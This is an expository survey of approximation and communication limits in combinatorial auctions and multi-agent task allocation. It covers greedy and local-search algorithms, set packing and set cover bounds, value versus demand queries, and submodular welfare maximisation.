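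The square root balances two kinds of mistake. Suppose the rule divided each value by s^p, with p between 0 and 1. If one agent wants all m tasks for slightly more than m^p, while m others want one task each for 1, the rule accepts the large bid and the ratio is close to m^(1−p). If one agent wants a single task for slightly more than 1, while another wants all m tasks for m^p, the rule accepts the small bid and the ratio is close to m^p. The larger of these two ratios is smallest at p = 1/2. Ranking by value alone (p = 0) or by value per task (p = 1) can lose a factor of nearly m.

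The √m guarantee and the m^(1/2−ε) limit leave almost no room for a better general algorithm, but the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 tasks, the rule is guaranteed to achieve only 1% of the optimum. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham mention experiments on random bids in which it performed far better. With suitable payments, the rule is also truthful for single-minded agents.

### Small bundles

Much better guarantees are possible if no bundle has more than k tasks. Winner determination is then the k-set packing problem, which matching algorithms solve exactly for k = 2. Kidney exchange is an example with k = 3. Each patient has a willing but incompatible donor, and two or three such pairs can trade donors in a cycle. Wang, Yu and Yu (2026) point out in *A (3/2+ε)-Approximation for Weighted 3-Set Packing* that choosing the best set of cycles, with no pair in more than one, is weighted 3-set packing.

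Ranking bids by value alone already gives a ratio of k. Procaccia and colleagues show that each bid this rule accepts can block at most k bids in the optimal solution, one for each of its tasks, and that no blocked bid is worth more than the accepted one.

Most improvements on this ratio use local search, which starts with some group of winners and admits new agents in place of those they conflict with, for as long as this helps. Comparing total values is a poor test of whether a swap helps. For example, consider nine tasks in a three-by-three grid, where three agents each want a different row and value it at 1, and three others each want a different column and value it at 3. If the search starts with the row agents as winners, the total is 3. Each column crosses all three rows, so admitting one column agent removes all three winners and leaves the total at 3. A search that tries one new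 agent at a time stops there, although the optimum, which selects all three column agents, is 9.

In 2000, Piotr Berman proposed comparing the sums of the squared values instead. The squared values of the three row agents sum to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and that of one column agent is 9, so the search makes the exchange. The other two column agents can then enter without displacing anyone. With large enough exchanges, this method achieves a ratio of (k + 1)/2 + ε, which is about 2 for bundles of three.

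Squaring overrates large bids. Replacing one agent whose value is 16 with three agents whose values are 6 each would raise the total from 16 to 18 but lower the sum of squares from 256 to 108. Théophile Thiery showed in 2023 that this flaw keeps the squared search from guaranteeing a ratio below √3 ≈ 1.732 for bundles of three, however large the exchanges. In October 2026, Tong and Xu's *Breaking the √3 Barrier for Maximum Weighted 3-Set Packing* achieved a ratio of 1.6908 by adding a second phase, which looks for exchanges that raise the ordinary total. A month later, Wang and colleagues reached 3/2 + ε by raising the values to the power 12/7 in the first phase instead of squaring them.

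This last algorithm is far from practical. Its first phase checks exchanges with up to 4^⌈1/ε⌉ − 1 newcomers at once. Guaranteeing a ratio below Tong and Xu's 1.6908 requires ε below 0.191, which means up to 4,095 newcomers.

*Improved Approximation for Weighted k-Set Packing via a Simple Two-Phase Approach* (Taziki and Zenklusen, 2026) gives the best ratio for large k, about 0.4226k plus a term of order log k. Its algorithm sorts the bids into groups of similar value, with randomly chosen boundaries. Starting with the most valuable group, it packs as many bids as it can, ignoring differences in value within a group. It then uses linear programming to find exchanges in which several new bids replace the same packed bid, so that the value lost by removing it is divided among them.

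| Largest bundle | Best ratio, any values | Best ratio, equal values | No polynomial-time algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 tasks | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 tasks | 3/2 + ε | 4/3 + ε | Less than 95/94 |
| k tasks, k large | 0.4226k + O(log k) | (k + 1)/3 + ε | k/(8 + ε) |
| No limit | √m | √m | m^(1/2−ε) |

The limits in the last column assume P ≠ NP, except the one for large k, which assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Lee, Svensson and Thiery (2024) were the first to prove a limit proportional to k, a factor of k/(12 + ε), in *Asymptotically Optimal Hardness for k-Set Packing and k-Matroid Intersection*. Minzer and Zheng (2025) raised it to k/(8 + ε) in *Near Optimal Hardness of Approximating k-CSP*.

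The reduction by Lee and colleagues starts from the problem of assigning each variable one of R values, where R is a prime number, so that as many constraints as possible hold. For each variable, they arrange R² items in a square grid and consider the lines y = ax + b, calculated modulo R. Two lines with different slopes always share an item, but different lines with the same slope never do. A packing can therefore use lines of only one slope in each grid, and that slope encodes the variable's value. Each constraint yields one bundle for every way to satisfy it, made up of one line from the grid of each variable involved. The largest packing then has exactly as many bundles as the largest number of constraints that can hold together.

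The limits on bundle size assume that each agent names a single bundle. An agent may instead offer a choice, such as "tasks A and B, or tasks C and D, but not both pairs". Adding the same fictitious item to all of this agent's bundles, and to no other agent's, makes them overlap so that at most one can win, but it also makes each bundle one item larger. When agents choose among pairs, this turns an easy matching problem into 3-set packing, and *The Winner Determination Problem* cites a 2001 proof by Van Hoesel and Müller that this case is NP-hard.

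### When every task must be done

In procurement, a buyer pays contractors to do the tasks, and every task must be done. Suppose each contractor offers to do any or all of the tasks in its bundle for one fixed price. The buyer wants the cheapest group of contractors whose bundles together contain all the tasks. The bundles may overlap, because a contractor can skip a task that another one does. Finding the cheapest such group is the weighted set cover problem.

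Under the natural greedy rule, the buyer repeatedly hires the contractor with the lowest price per task not yet covered. Suppose there are four tasks. One contractor offers to do all of them for 12.1, and four others each offer to do a different one, for 3, 4, 6 and 12. At first the large offer costs 3.03 per task, so the buyer hires the contractor who charges 3. With three tasks left, the large offer costs 4.03 per task, so the buyer hires the one who charges 4. The offers of 6 and 12 then win against 6.05 and 12.1 per task. The buyer pays 25 instead of 12.1, a ratio of 2.07.

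Vašek Chvátal proved in 1979 that the ratio is never worse than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is at most 1 + ln m. The bound follows from splitting each price the rule pays evenly among the newly covered tasks. When the rule covers the first task of a contractor in the optimal group with s tasks and price c, that contractor is available for c/s per task, so the rule pays at most c/s for the first task. It pays at most c/(s − 1) for the second, and so on up to c for the last. The contractor's tasks therefore cost at most c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s) in total, and summing over the optimal group gives the bound.

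With 1,000 tasks, the bound is about 7.5, while the greedy rule for winner determination guarantees only √1000 ≈ 31.6. A bad choice in procurement wastes money but leaves every other offer open, whereas a bad choice of winner can permanently shut out many other agents. Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover achieves a ratio of (1 − ε) ln m unless P = NP, so the logarithmic bound is essentially the best possible.

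These guarantees depend on being allowed to have a task done twice. If contractors insist on doing their whole bundle and no task may be done twice, even deciding whether an acceptable group of contractors exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation ratio unless P = NP.

### One optimum, two ratios

Whether an allocation problem is easy to approximate can depend on whether one measures the value of the accepted bids or of the rejected ones. In winner determination, the values of all the bids add up to a fixed total, so maximizing the total accepted value also minimizes the total rejected value. Yet no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor n^(1−ε) of the maximum accepted value unless P = NP, while a very simple one gets within a factor of 2 of the minimum rejected value.

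When all values are equal, this algorithm goes through the pairs of overlapping bids and rejects both bids in a pair unless it has already rejected one of them. The pairs it rejects have no bids in common, and every allocation must reject at least one bid from each of them, so the algorithm rejects at most twice as many bids as necessary. Bar-Yehuda and Even extended the guarantee to unequal values in 1981. Khot and Regev showed in 2008 that achieving any constant ratio below 2 is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture holds.

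Suppose there are 100 bids worth 1 each, in 50 overlapping pairs. The optimum accepts 50 bids and rejects 50. The algorithm rejects all 100, so it accepts nothing, even though its loss is within a factor of 2 of the lowest possible. The same guarantee is excellent when there are 1,000 bids and the optimum rejects only 10, because the algorithm then rejects at most 20 and accepts at least 980, compared with the optimum's 990.

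As the three-agent table showed, an approximation ratio for cost does not carry over to net value, and the buyer can even end up with a loss. In the four-task procurement example, suppose each finished task is worth 6 to the buyer, or 24 for all four. The best group of contractors costs 12.1, which leaves a net value of 24 − 12.1 = 11.9. The greedy rule picks a group that costs 25, which is within a factor of 2.07 of the lowest cost but leaves the buyer with 24 − 25 = −1.

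### Tasks that need a team

If a task needs several agents, each combination of the task and a possible team can be treated as a bid on a bundle containing the task and each member's time. When each agent can join only one team and no task needs more than q agents, finding the most valuable set of teams is weighted set packing with bundles of at most q + 1 items. A two-person job whose value depends on who works together gives bundles of three items, so the algorithm of Wang and colleagues guarantees a ratio of 3/2 + ε for such jobs.

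Shehory and Kraus studied how to minimize cost in *Methods for Task Allocation via Agent Coalition Formation* (1998). They limit teams, which they call coalitions, to at most k agents to keep the number of possible coalitions manageable. Thirty agents can form over a billion coalitions, but only 4,525 with three members or fewer. The agents divide the work of evaluating the coalitions among themselves, then repeatedly form the one with the lowest cost per member. If agents may belong to several coalitions, this is the greedy rule for set cover, where the elements to be covered are agents rather than tasks. The total cost is then at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum, or 1.83 times for coalitions of up to three.

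Chvátal's argument relies on being able to choose an optimal coalition at its original cost even after other coalitions have claimed some of its members. When each agent can join only one coalition, this may be impossible, because the remaining members may be unable to do the task.

Sandholm, Larson, Andersson, Shehory and Tohmé dropped the limit on coalition size in *Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1999). In their model, each coalition can have any non-negative value, and the aim is to divide the n agents into coalitions with the highest total value. They asked how many divisions an algorithm must examine before it can guarantee any bound at all on the ratio between the highest possible total and the best total it has found.

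The fewest divisions an algorithm can examine and still guarantee a ratio to the optimal value is 2^(n−1), the number of ways to keep all n agents together or split them into two coalitions. Every possible coalition appears in one of these divisions, so the best of them is worth at least as much as the most valuable single coalition. The optimal division has at most n coalitions, so it is worth at most n times as much as the best division examined. An algorithm that examines fewer divisions must miss some coalition, which could be worth any amount, so it cannot guarantee a ratio. This limit holds even if P = NP, because it comes from the number of values the algorithm has to look up.

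Examining one more division, in which every agent works alone, roughly halves the ratio. The agents who work alone in the optimal division together contribute no more than the value of this extra division. The other coalitions in the optimal division have at least two members each, so there are at most half as many of them as there are remaining agents. Together, these two bounds give a ratio of n/2, rounded up if n is odd. For 20 agents, searching 524,289 of the roughly 52 trillion possible divisions is thus guaranteed to find one with at least a tenth of the highest total value.

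## When describing preferences is the bottleneck

An agent whose preferences follow no simple pattern, unlike a single-minded agent, may have a different value for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty sets of m items. With 30 items, that is more than a billion numbers. Nisan and Segal (2002) noted in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems* that even an agent that never wants more than six of the 30 items could need over half a million numbers to describe its preferences.

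Allocation can therefore be hard in two ways. It is computationally hard if finding a good allocation takes too many steps even when all the valuations are available. It is hard in terms of communication if the agents must exchange too much information before anyone can identify a good allocation.

Preferences that are hard to describe don't necessarily make allocation hard to compute, or vice versa. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) point out in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* that allocation can be NP-hard for just two agents whose valuations are read-once formulas, short expressions in which each item appears only once. Conversely, if two agents with arbitrary valuations supplied complete tables, a program could compare all 2^m ways to divide the items in roughly the time it takes to read the tables. With 40 items, however, each table would have about a trillion entries.

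### Two agents and half the items

In 1979, Andrew Yao introduced the standard way of measuring communication. Each agent knows only its own valuation. The agents take turns sending messages, which may depend on the sender's valuation and all earlier messages. They have unlimited computing time and follow the protocol honestly, and communication is measured by the number of bits sent in the worst case. Lower bounds in this model hold even if P = NP, because an agent cannot compute what the others have not yet revealed.

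Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, showed that allocating m items efficiently can require communication exponential in m, even with only two agents. Let m be even. Both agents value any set of fewer than m/2 items at 0 and any set of more than m/2 items at 1. Each agent values each set of exactly m/2 items at either 0 or 1, and only that agent knows which.

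Giving all the items to one agent yields a welfare of 1. A welfare of 2 requires both agents to receive a set worth 1, so each must get exactly half the items. With four items there are six ways to do this, for example with these values:

| Agent 1 gets | Value to agent 1 | Agent 2 gets | Value to agent 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | C, D | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 0 | B, D | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | B, C | 1 | 2 |
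| B, C | 0 | A, D | 0 | 0 |
| B, D | 1 | A, C | 0 | 1 |
| C, D | 0 | A, B | 1 | 1 |

Only the third split reaches 2. If agent 2 valued B and C at 0, the maximum would be 1.

Each agent thus holds a private list of N bits, one for each split, where N = C(m, m/2) is the number of ways to choose m/2 items out of m. The agents are looking for a split where both lists have a 1. Deciding whether one exists is the set disjointness problem.

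A protocol that always finds the best allocation, or even guarantees a ratio below 2, needs at least N bits in the worst case:

1. For every possible list x of agent 1, pair it with the opposite list for agent 2, which has a 0 wherever x has a 1 and a 1 wherever x has a 0. This gives 2^N pairs.
2. If the agents never send more than N − 1 bits, at most 2^(N−1) different exchanges of messages are possible. Two of the pairs, built from different lists x and x′, must therefore lead to the same exchange.
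3. Now swap the partners, so that x meets the opposite of x′, and x′ meets the opposite of x. Each agent still sees the same messages as before, so it sends the same replies. Both swapped pairs therefore end with the same allocation.
4. Since x and x′ differ, one of them, say x, has a 1 somewhere that x′ has a 0. The opposite of x′ has a 1 there too, so the pair of x and the opposite of x′ can reach a welfare of 2. The protocol must give this pair a split where x has a 1 and x′ has a 0.
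5. The other swapped pair receives the same split. But x′ has a 0 there, and so does the opposite of x. This pair gets a welfare of 0, although giving everything to one agent would have yielded 1.

With m = 4 items, the bound N is only 6 bits. With m = 40, it is about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years of continuous typing. Adding two more items almost quadruples N. The bound is nearly exact, because agent 1 can send its whole list and agent 2 can then announce the allocation.

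When values can be any real numbers, finding the exact optimum requires communicating at least 2^m − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one agent's preferences in full. Nisan and Segal derive this from the result that any protocol that finds an optimal allocation, even one that doesn't use prices, reveals enough information to construct prices that support the allocation. At these prices, no agent would prefer a different set, and no other allocation would bring in more revenue.

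In some markets one price per item is enough, but in general each agent needs its own price for every set. For example, agent 2's valuation can mirror agent 1's so that every division of the items has the same welfare. The only supporting prices are then the agents' own values, up to an added constant, so revealing the prices reveals a whole valuation.

### The limit for many agents

A ratio of n takes very little communication. Every agent names its value for the full set of items, and the highest bidder gets everything. Nisan and Segal proved that any protocol with a ratio below n must use at least

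ln 2 × e^(m/(2n²)) / n²

bits. With 10,000 items and 10 agents, this is about 3.6 × 10^19 bits. With 100 agents, the formula gives less than one bit, so it rules nothing out.

The proof uses a large collection of ways to divide the items into n parts, in which every part of one division overlaps every part of any other. Choosing divisions at random shows that such a collection can contain about e^(m/(2n²))/n of them. Each agent has a private list of some of these divisions. Agent i values a set at 1 if it contains part i of a division on its list, and at 0 otherwise. If one division is on every agent's list, giving each agent its part of that division satisfies all n agents. If no two agents have a division in common, any sets wanted by two different agents overlap, so only one agent can be satisfied. Telling these two cases apart is a version of set disjointness for n agents.

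The bound grows exponentially in a power of m when n = m^(1/2−ε), so no protocol with polynomially many bits can guarantee a ratio below m^(1/2−ε). The computational limit for single-minded agents has the same form, but it arises from different cases:

| | Computational limit | Communication limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | Many agents that each want one set | Agents that would each accept any of exponentially many sets |
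| Scarce resource | Computing time | Bits exchanged |
| No ratio below | m^(1/2−ε) | m^(1/2−ε) |
| Assumption | P ≠ NP | None |
| Ratio achieved | √m | √m |

If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find the optimum for single-minded agents, but the limit for agents with general valuations would not change.

The greedy rule of Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham achieves an approximation ratio of √m in both settings. For general valuations, it runs in rounds. Each agent that has not yet won names the set of remaining items with the highest ratio of value to the square root of size, and the agent with the highest ratio wins its set. This takes at most n(n + 1)/2 bids. However, the procedure assumes that agents bid honestly. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) reports that the best known deterministic truthful mechanisms achieve only an approximation ratio of order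 m/log m.

The exponential bound holds even with random choices and occasional errors. For some probability distributions over valuations, agents must exchange exponentially many bits on average to achieve higher average welfare than selling everything as one bundle would. Nisan and Segal do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

Agents with simple preferences can also make communication harder for the others. Qiu and colleagues arrange the items in a grid with one row for each of several agents. Each of these row agents wants only items from its own row, so they do not compete with one another. Each also has a long private list of small groups of columns that would satisfy it. The construction then adds single-minded agents that each want one whole column. To leave most columns intact, the row agents should all use the same small group of columns, but finding a group that suits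 all of them can take exponentially many bits. As the number of row agents grows, no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee a ratio below 2 by any fixed margin, even though the single-minded agents can describe their own preferences in full.

### Value queries and demand queries

In practice, an auctioneer asks agents about selected parts of their valuations. In a value query, the auctioneer names a set S and the agent replies with its value v(S). In a demand query, the auctioneer names a price p_j for each item j, and the agent replies with the set it would buy, which is a set S that maximises

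v(S) − Σ_{j∈S} p_j.

Suppose an agent values item A at 3, item B at 4 and both together at 10. If A costs 5 and B costs 4, the agent would lose 2 by buying only A, break even by buying only B, and gain 1 by buying both, so it asks for both.

A value query requires the agent to appraise only one set, but that set may have nothing to do with its plans. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) compares this to asking a shopper who wants to bake a cake for the value of 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts. It is easier for the shopper to answer a demand query by looking at the price tags and deciding what to buy. For software agents, value queries can be the easier kind. A program that computes the agent's valuation answers a value query in one run, while a demand query requires finding the best of 2^m sets, which is NP-hard for some valuations.

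A moderate number of demand queries can replace a value query. To find v(S), the auctioneer adds the items of S one at a time. Items already added are free, items not yet considered have a prohibitive price, and the auctioneer varies the price of the next item to find the price at which the agent stops buying it. That price is the item's added value, and the added values sum to v(S). Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, show that this takes at most m × t demand queries if values have t binary digits.

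The reverse can take exponentially many queries. In an example by Blumrosen and Nisan, agent 1 values every set at 2 per item, except for one secret set of m/2 items that is worth 2 more than that. Agent 2 values every non-empty set at 2 per item plus 1, and the auctioneer knows agent 2's values. With 40 items, giving agent 1 the secret set and agent 2 the rest yields 42 + 41 = 83, while no other allocation yields more than 81.

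One demand query at a price of 2.05 per item finds the secret set, because that set costs 41 and is worth 42, while every other non-empty set costs more than it is worth. With value queries, the auctioneer may have to ask about all but one of the 1.4 × 10^11 sets of 20 items, because every other one is worth 40.

Missing the secret set loses little value here, but demand queries also allow much better approximation guarantees. Blumrosen and Nisan achieve a ratio of at most 4√m with polynomially many demand queries. Their algorithm repeatedly serves the agent with the highest value per item, then checks whether giving everything to one agent would be better. It needs this check because ranking by value per item alone can lose a factor of nearly m.

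With polynomially many value queries, no algorithm achieves a ratio better than order m/log m. Blumrosen and Nisan prove this by secretly dividing the items into k equal parts, one for each of k agents. An agent values a set at 1 if it contains the agent's part or more than half of all the items, and at 0 otherwise. A query about at most half the items reveals something only if the set contains the agent's whole part, which has probability at most 2^(−m/k). With a million items and 20,000 agents, guaranteeing a ratio below 20,000 therefore takes about 2^50, or 10^15, value queries, while the demand-query algorithm guarantees a ratio of 4,000.

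Demand queries are also useful for solving linear programs. Suppose agents could receive fractions of sets. Finding the best fractional allocation is a linear program with a variable for every agent and every set, far too many to write down. Its dual, an equivalent problem with the same optimal value, has only m prices p_j and n utilities u_i. The aim is to minimise their sum, subject to

u_i ≥ v_i(S) − Σ_{j∈S} p_j

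for every agent i and set S. There are exponentially many constraints, but one demand query to each agent finds the set that comes closest to violating them, or violates them most. The ellipsoid method needs only this information to solve the program in polynomial time. Several algorithms for agents with diminishing returns start from the fractional solution and round it to a real allocation.

### Where demand queries fall short

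Some information that agents could easily exchange is very hard to obtain through demand queries. Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, return to the two agents who each want half the items, but assume that each accepts more than half of the N possible splits, so at least one split must suit both.

The agents can find a split that suits both by repeatedly dividing the candidate splits into two groups. Each agent reports how many splits it accepts in each group, and they keep a group in which the two counts total more than the number of splits. Such a group always exists and contains a split that suits both. The search takes at most about 4(log₂ N)² bits, or 5,500 bits for 40 items. Using only demand queries, it can take at least N/2 − 1 queries, or 69 billion for 40 items, even if the auctioneer can set a separate price for every set. The auctioneer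 learns one favourite set from each reply, but not how many other sets the agent would accept.

Many practical auctions restrict demand queries further by charging the same price for every copy of an item. Soumalias and colleagues give an example with ten identical copies. Agent 1 values one or more copies at 100, while agent 2 values x copies at 9x + x²/25. The best allocation gives agent 1 one copy and agent 2 nine, for a welfare of 100 + 84.24 = 184.24. But agent 2 never asks for nine copies, because its average value per copy rises with the number it gets. It wants all ten below a price of 9.40 and none above it. An auction that considers only the sets agents have asked for can therefore achieve a welfare of at most 100, and the best allocation's welfare is 1.84 times that. A single value query would reveal agent 2's value for nine copies.

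Soumalias and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of query, using machine learning to choose most of them. In simulations based on Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, they asked each bidder 40 demand queries and then 60 value queries. The allocations fell short of the maximum welfare by 4.8% on average, compared with 6.9% for an earlier method that used 100 demand queries and 7.8% for one that used 100 value queries. These results are consistent with the exponential bounds because the bounds concern the worst case over all possible valuations, whereas the simulated bidders' values follow patterns that a learning algorithm can exploit.

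## Tasks with diminishing returns

The limits of order √m come from agents that want several tasks together or not at all. If tasks never complement one another, polynomial communication can guarantee at least half of the highest welfare, and all of it for one class of valuations. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) arranges several versions of this assumption as nested classes. The four main ones, from narrowest to widest, are gross substitutes, submodular, XOS and subadditive valuations.

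In all four, agents want the tasks, as firms want contracts, and an extra task never makes an agent worse off. The price of a task is the fee an agent pays for the right to do it.

### Four classes of valuations

A valuation satisfies gross substitutes if raising the prices of some tasks never makes the agent drop a task whose price has stayed the same. For example, a repair firm might have two technicians, each free for one job. If the fee for one of its two jobs rises, the firm may replace that job with a third, but it has no reason to give up the job whose fee has not changed.

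A valuation is submodular if a task adds less, or at least no more, the more tasks the agent already has. Formally, for any sets S ⊆ T and any task x outside T,

v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {x}) − v(T).

A surveyor who earns a fixed amount per square kilometre photographed has a valuation with diminishing returns if the areas overlap, because each new area contains less unphotographed ground. So does a contractor whose client caps the number of paid hours.

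That contractor also shows that submodular valuations need not satisfy gross substitutes. Suppose the cap is 4 hours, tasks A and B take 2 hours each, task C takes 4, and an hour is worth 1. At fees of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the contractor takes A and B, for a gain of 4 − 1 = 3. If the fee for A rises to 2, it takes C alone, for a gain of 2. It drops B although B's fee has not changed, because B was worth taking only with A, which filled the rest of the week.

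Gross substitutes is a fragile condition. The overlap of two tasks is the amount by which the pair is worth less than the two tasks separately. Lehmann and colleagues prove a result equivalent to saying that, under gross substitutes, the two smallest of the three overlaps among any three tasks must be equal. The contractor's overlaps are 0, 2 and 2, so the condition fails. Tiny changes to an agent's values can break such an equality, whereas many submodular valuations stay submodular under any small change.

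XOS valuations are the maximum of several additive ones. The agent has a number of price lists, adds up the entries for its tasks on each list, and uses the list with the highest total. For example, a courier can either make one express delivery for 2 or load a van and deliver any number of parcels for 1 each. One parcel is worth 2 to the courier, two parcels are still worth 2, and three are worth 3. The third parcel adds more than the second, so this valuation is not submodular. Every submodular valuation is XOS, however. For each order of the tasks, one can write a list that gives each task the value it adds to those before it, and the maximum over all these lists reproduces the valuation. (The name stands for "XOR of ORs of singletons", an expression in a language for writing bids.)

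A valuation is subadditive if v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T) for all sets S and T. Suppose a firm can charge its clients only as much as a rival would, and the rival does one job for 2 and two jobs for 3. One, two and three jobs are then worth 2, 3 and 5 to the firm. This valuation is not XOS, because in any list where the three jobs total 5, the two largest entries would total at least 10/3, but two jobs are worth only 3. Once the firm has one job, either of the others would add 1, while both together would add 3. Subadditive valuations can therefore contain complements that appear only after the agent has received something. The haulage firm that wants a return load or nothing lies outside all four classes.

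### Prices that clear the market

With gross substitutes, the best allocation can be found exactly, because there are prices at which all agents can receive a set of tasks they like best at the same time, and any task that nobody receives has a price of zero. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford proved in 1982 that such prices always exist for gross substitutes.

An allocation with market-clearing prices has the highest possible welfare. Let S_i be agent i's set in this allocation, T_i its set in any other, and p(S) the total price of the tasks in S. Since agent i likes S_i best,

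v_i(S_i) − p(S_i) ≥ v_i(T_i) − p(T_i).

We add these inequalities over all agents. The prices on the left sum to the total price of all tasks, because unassigned tasks have price zero. The prices on the right sum to at most that total. The values on the left therefore sum to at least as much as the values on the right.

The same argument works if agents may receive fractions of sets, because the inequality holds for each of those sets. The linear program over fractional allocations therefore has an optimal solution that uses no fractions. Demand queries are enough to solve that program in polynomial time.

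Kelso and Crawford's proof also suggests an auction in which all prices start at zero and each agent names a set it likes best. The auctioneer raises the price of every task that more than one agent wants by a small amount ε, and repeats this until no two agents want the same task. Under gross substitutes, an agent never drops a task because other tasks have become more expensive. A small enough ε brings welfare as close to the maximum as desired. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015) gives an exact algorithm that takes about nm + m³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It relies on the fact that an allocation is optimal if there are prices at which no agent wants to add, remove or swap a single task.

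Outside this class, market-clearing prices may not exist. Let agent 1 be the contractor with the 4-hour cap. Agent 2 wants either A or B, for a value of 2, and gains nothing from having both. Agent 3 wants only C, also for 2. The best real allocation has a welfare of 6, for instance with agent 1 doing C and agent 2 doing A. With fractions, 7 is possible:

| | Fractional allocation | Value |
|---|---|---|
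| Agent 1 | Half of {A, B} and half of {C} | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Agent 2 | Half of {A} and half of {B} | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Agent 3 | Half of {C} | 1 |

If any prices cleared this market, no fractional allocation could beat the best real one.

### The greedy rule

The welfare problem is NP-hard even for two agents with capped values, and Lehmann and colleagues show that it remains NP-hard when only one of them has a cap. For submodular valuations they therefore propose a greedy rule that takes the tasks in any order and gives each one to the agent for whom it adds the most value to the tasks that agent already has. The rule needs about n × m value queries, and its approximation ratio is 2.

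The proof looks at what the first step can spoil. Suppose the rule gives task 1 to agent j, who values it at p. What remains is a smaller problem with m − 1 tasks, in which agent j's values are those that sets of tasks would add to task 1. Take the best allocation of the original problem and delete task 1 from it. This reduces welfare for at most two reasons:

1. The agent that held task 1 in the best allocation loses it. By diminishing returns, it loses at most the value of task 1 on its own, which is at most p because agent j had the highest value.
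2. Agent j already has task 1, so its other tasks may add less than before. They still add at least their old value minus p, because having task 1 as well cannot make agent j worse off.

The optimum of the smaller problem is thus at most 2p below the original optimum, while the rule has gained p. The smaller problem is also submodular, so the same argument applies at every later step. The optimum is therefore at most twice what the rule achieves.

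The ratio of 2 can occur with two tasks, A and B. Agent 1 values A alone, B alone or both together at 1, and agent 2 values A at 1 and B at 0. If the rule starts with A and breaks the tie in favour of agent 1, B then adds no value for either agent. Welfare is 1, whereas giving A to agent 2 and B to agent 1 would achieve 2.

The guarantee weakens gradually when tasks complement one another a little. If having other tasks can increase a task's value by a factor of up to *a* ≥ 1, the same rule has a ratio of 1 + *a*.

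### Handing out tasks gradually

In 2008, Jan Vondrák found a way to avoid committing a whole task too early. His continuous greedy algorithm hands out all the tasks simultaneously, in tiny portions, between time 0 and time 1. Let y_ij be agent i's share of task j. The algorithm treats the shares as probabilities. If R_i is a random set that contains each task j independently with probability y_ij, the expected welfare is

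F(y) = Σ_i E[v_i(R_i)].

At each moment, the algorithm estimates how much value each task would add on average to each agent's random set if the set did not already contain it. For each task, it increases the share of the agent with the highest estimate at rate 1, so it has fully allocated every task by time 1.

In the two-task example, only agent 1 has a use for B, so its share of B grows from the start. At time t, task A would therefore add only 1 − t on average for agent 1, but still 1 for agent 2. The algorithm gives the shares of A to agent 2 and finds the optimum of 2.

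In general, the ratio follows from the speed at which F grows:

1. Let OPT be the highest welfare and O_i agent i's set in the best allocation. If each agent received O_i on top of its random set, total welfare would be at least OPT. By diminishing returns, the tasks in O_i add no more together than the sum of what each would add separately.
2. Adding these amounts over all the tasks therefore gives at least OPT − F(y). The algorithm picks the agent with the highest figure for each task, so F grows at least this fast: dF/dt ≥ OPT − F.
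3. F starts at zero or above, and this inequality gives F ≥ (1 − e^(−t)) × OPT. At time 1, F is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum.

A separate lottery for each task turns the shares into a real allocation. Agent i wins task j with probability y_ij. Each agent's set then has the same distribution as R_i, so the expected welfare equals F. The ratio is e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

A computer has to take small steps and estimate the averages by sampling. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem under Bandit Feedback* (2026) puts the number of value queries at up to (nm)^8 with the standard choices that guarantee the ratio. For 10 agents and 20 tasks, that is up to 2.6 × 10^18 queries, while the greedy rule needs about 200.

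Later algorithms are much faster and do not need random choices. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2024) gives a local search that comes within any fixed ε of the same fraction of the optimum. Like Berman's search for set packing, this search compares solutions by a quantity other than their total value. For task allocation, it evaluates the total welfare about nm² times, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on ε.

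The ratio also improves if returns diminish only slightly. Suppose a task always adds at least a fraction 1 − c of its stand-alone value, however many other tasks the agent has. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) splits the valuation into an additive part, which counts each task at the value it would add if assigned last, and a remainder. A modified continuous greedy algorithm obtains all of the additive part and a fraction 1 − 1/e of the remainder, which gives a ratio of e/(e − c). If tasks never lose more than 20% of their value, the ratio is about 1.08.

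### The limit for value queries

For general submodular valuations, no algorithm that makes polynomially many value queries can improve on an approximation ratio of e/(e − 1) by any fixed margin. Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák (2007) prove this in *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions*, using two valuations that allow very different welfare but return the same value for almost every query.

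Divide the tasks secretly into k equal groups, one for each of k agents. All the agents have the same valuation. For a set S, let x_j be the fraction of group j that S contains, and let x be the average of these fractions. The two possible valuations are

f(S) = 1 − (1 − x_1)(1 − x_2)⋯(1 − x_k) and g(S) = 1 − (1 − x)^k.

Under f, a complete group is worth 1, so giving each agent one group yields a welfare of k. Under g, an agent's value depends only on the number of tasks it receives. An equal division is best and is worth 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k to each agent.

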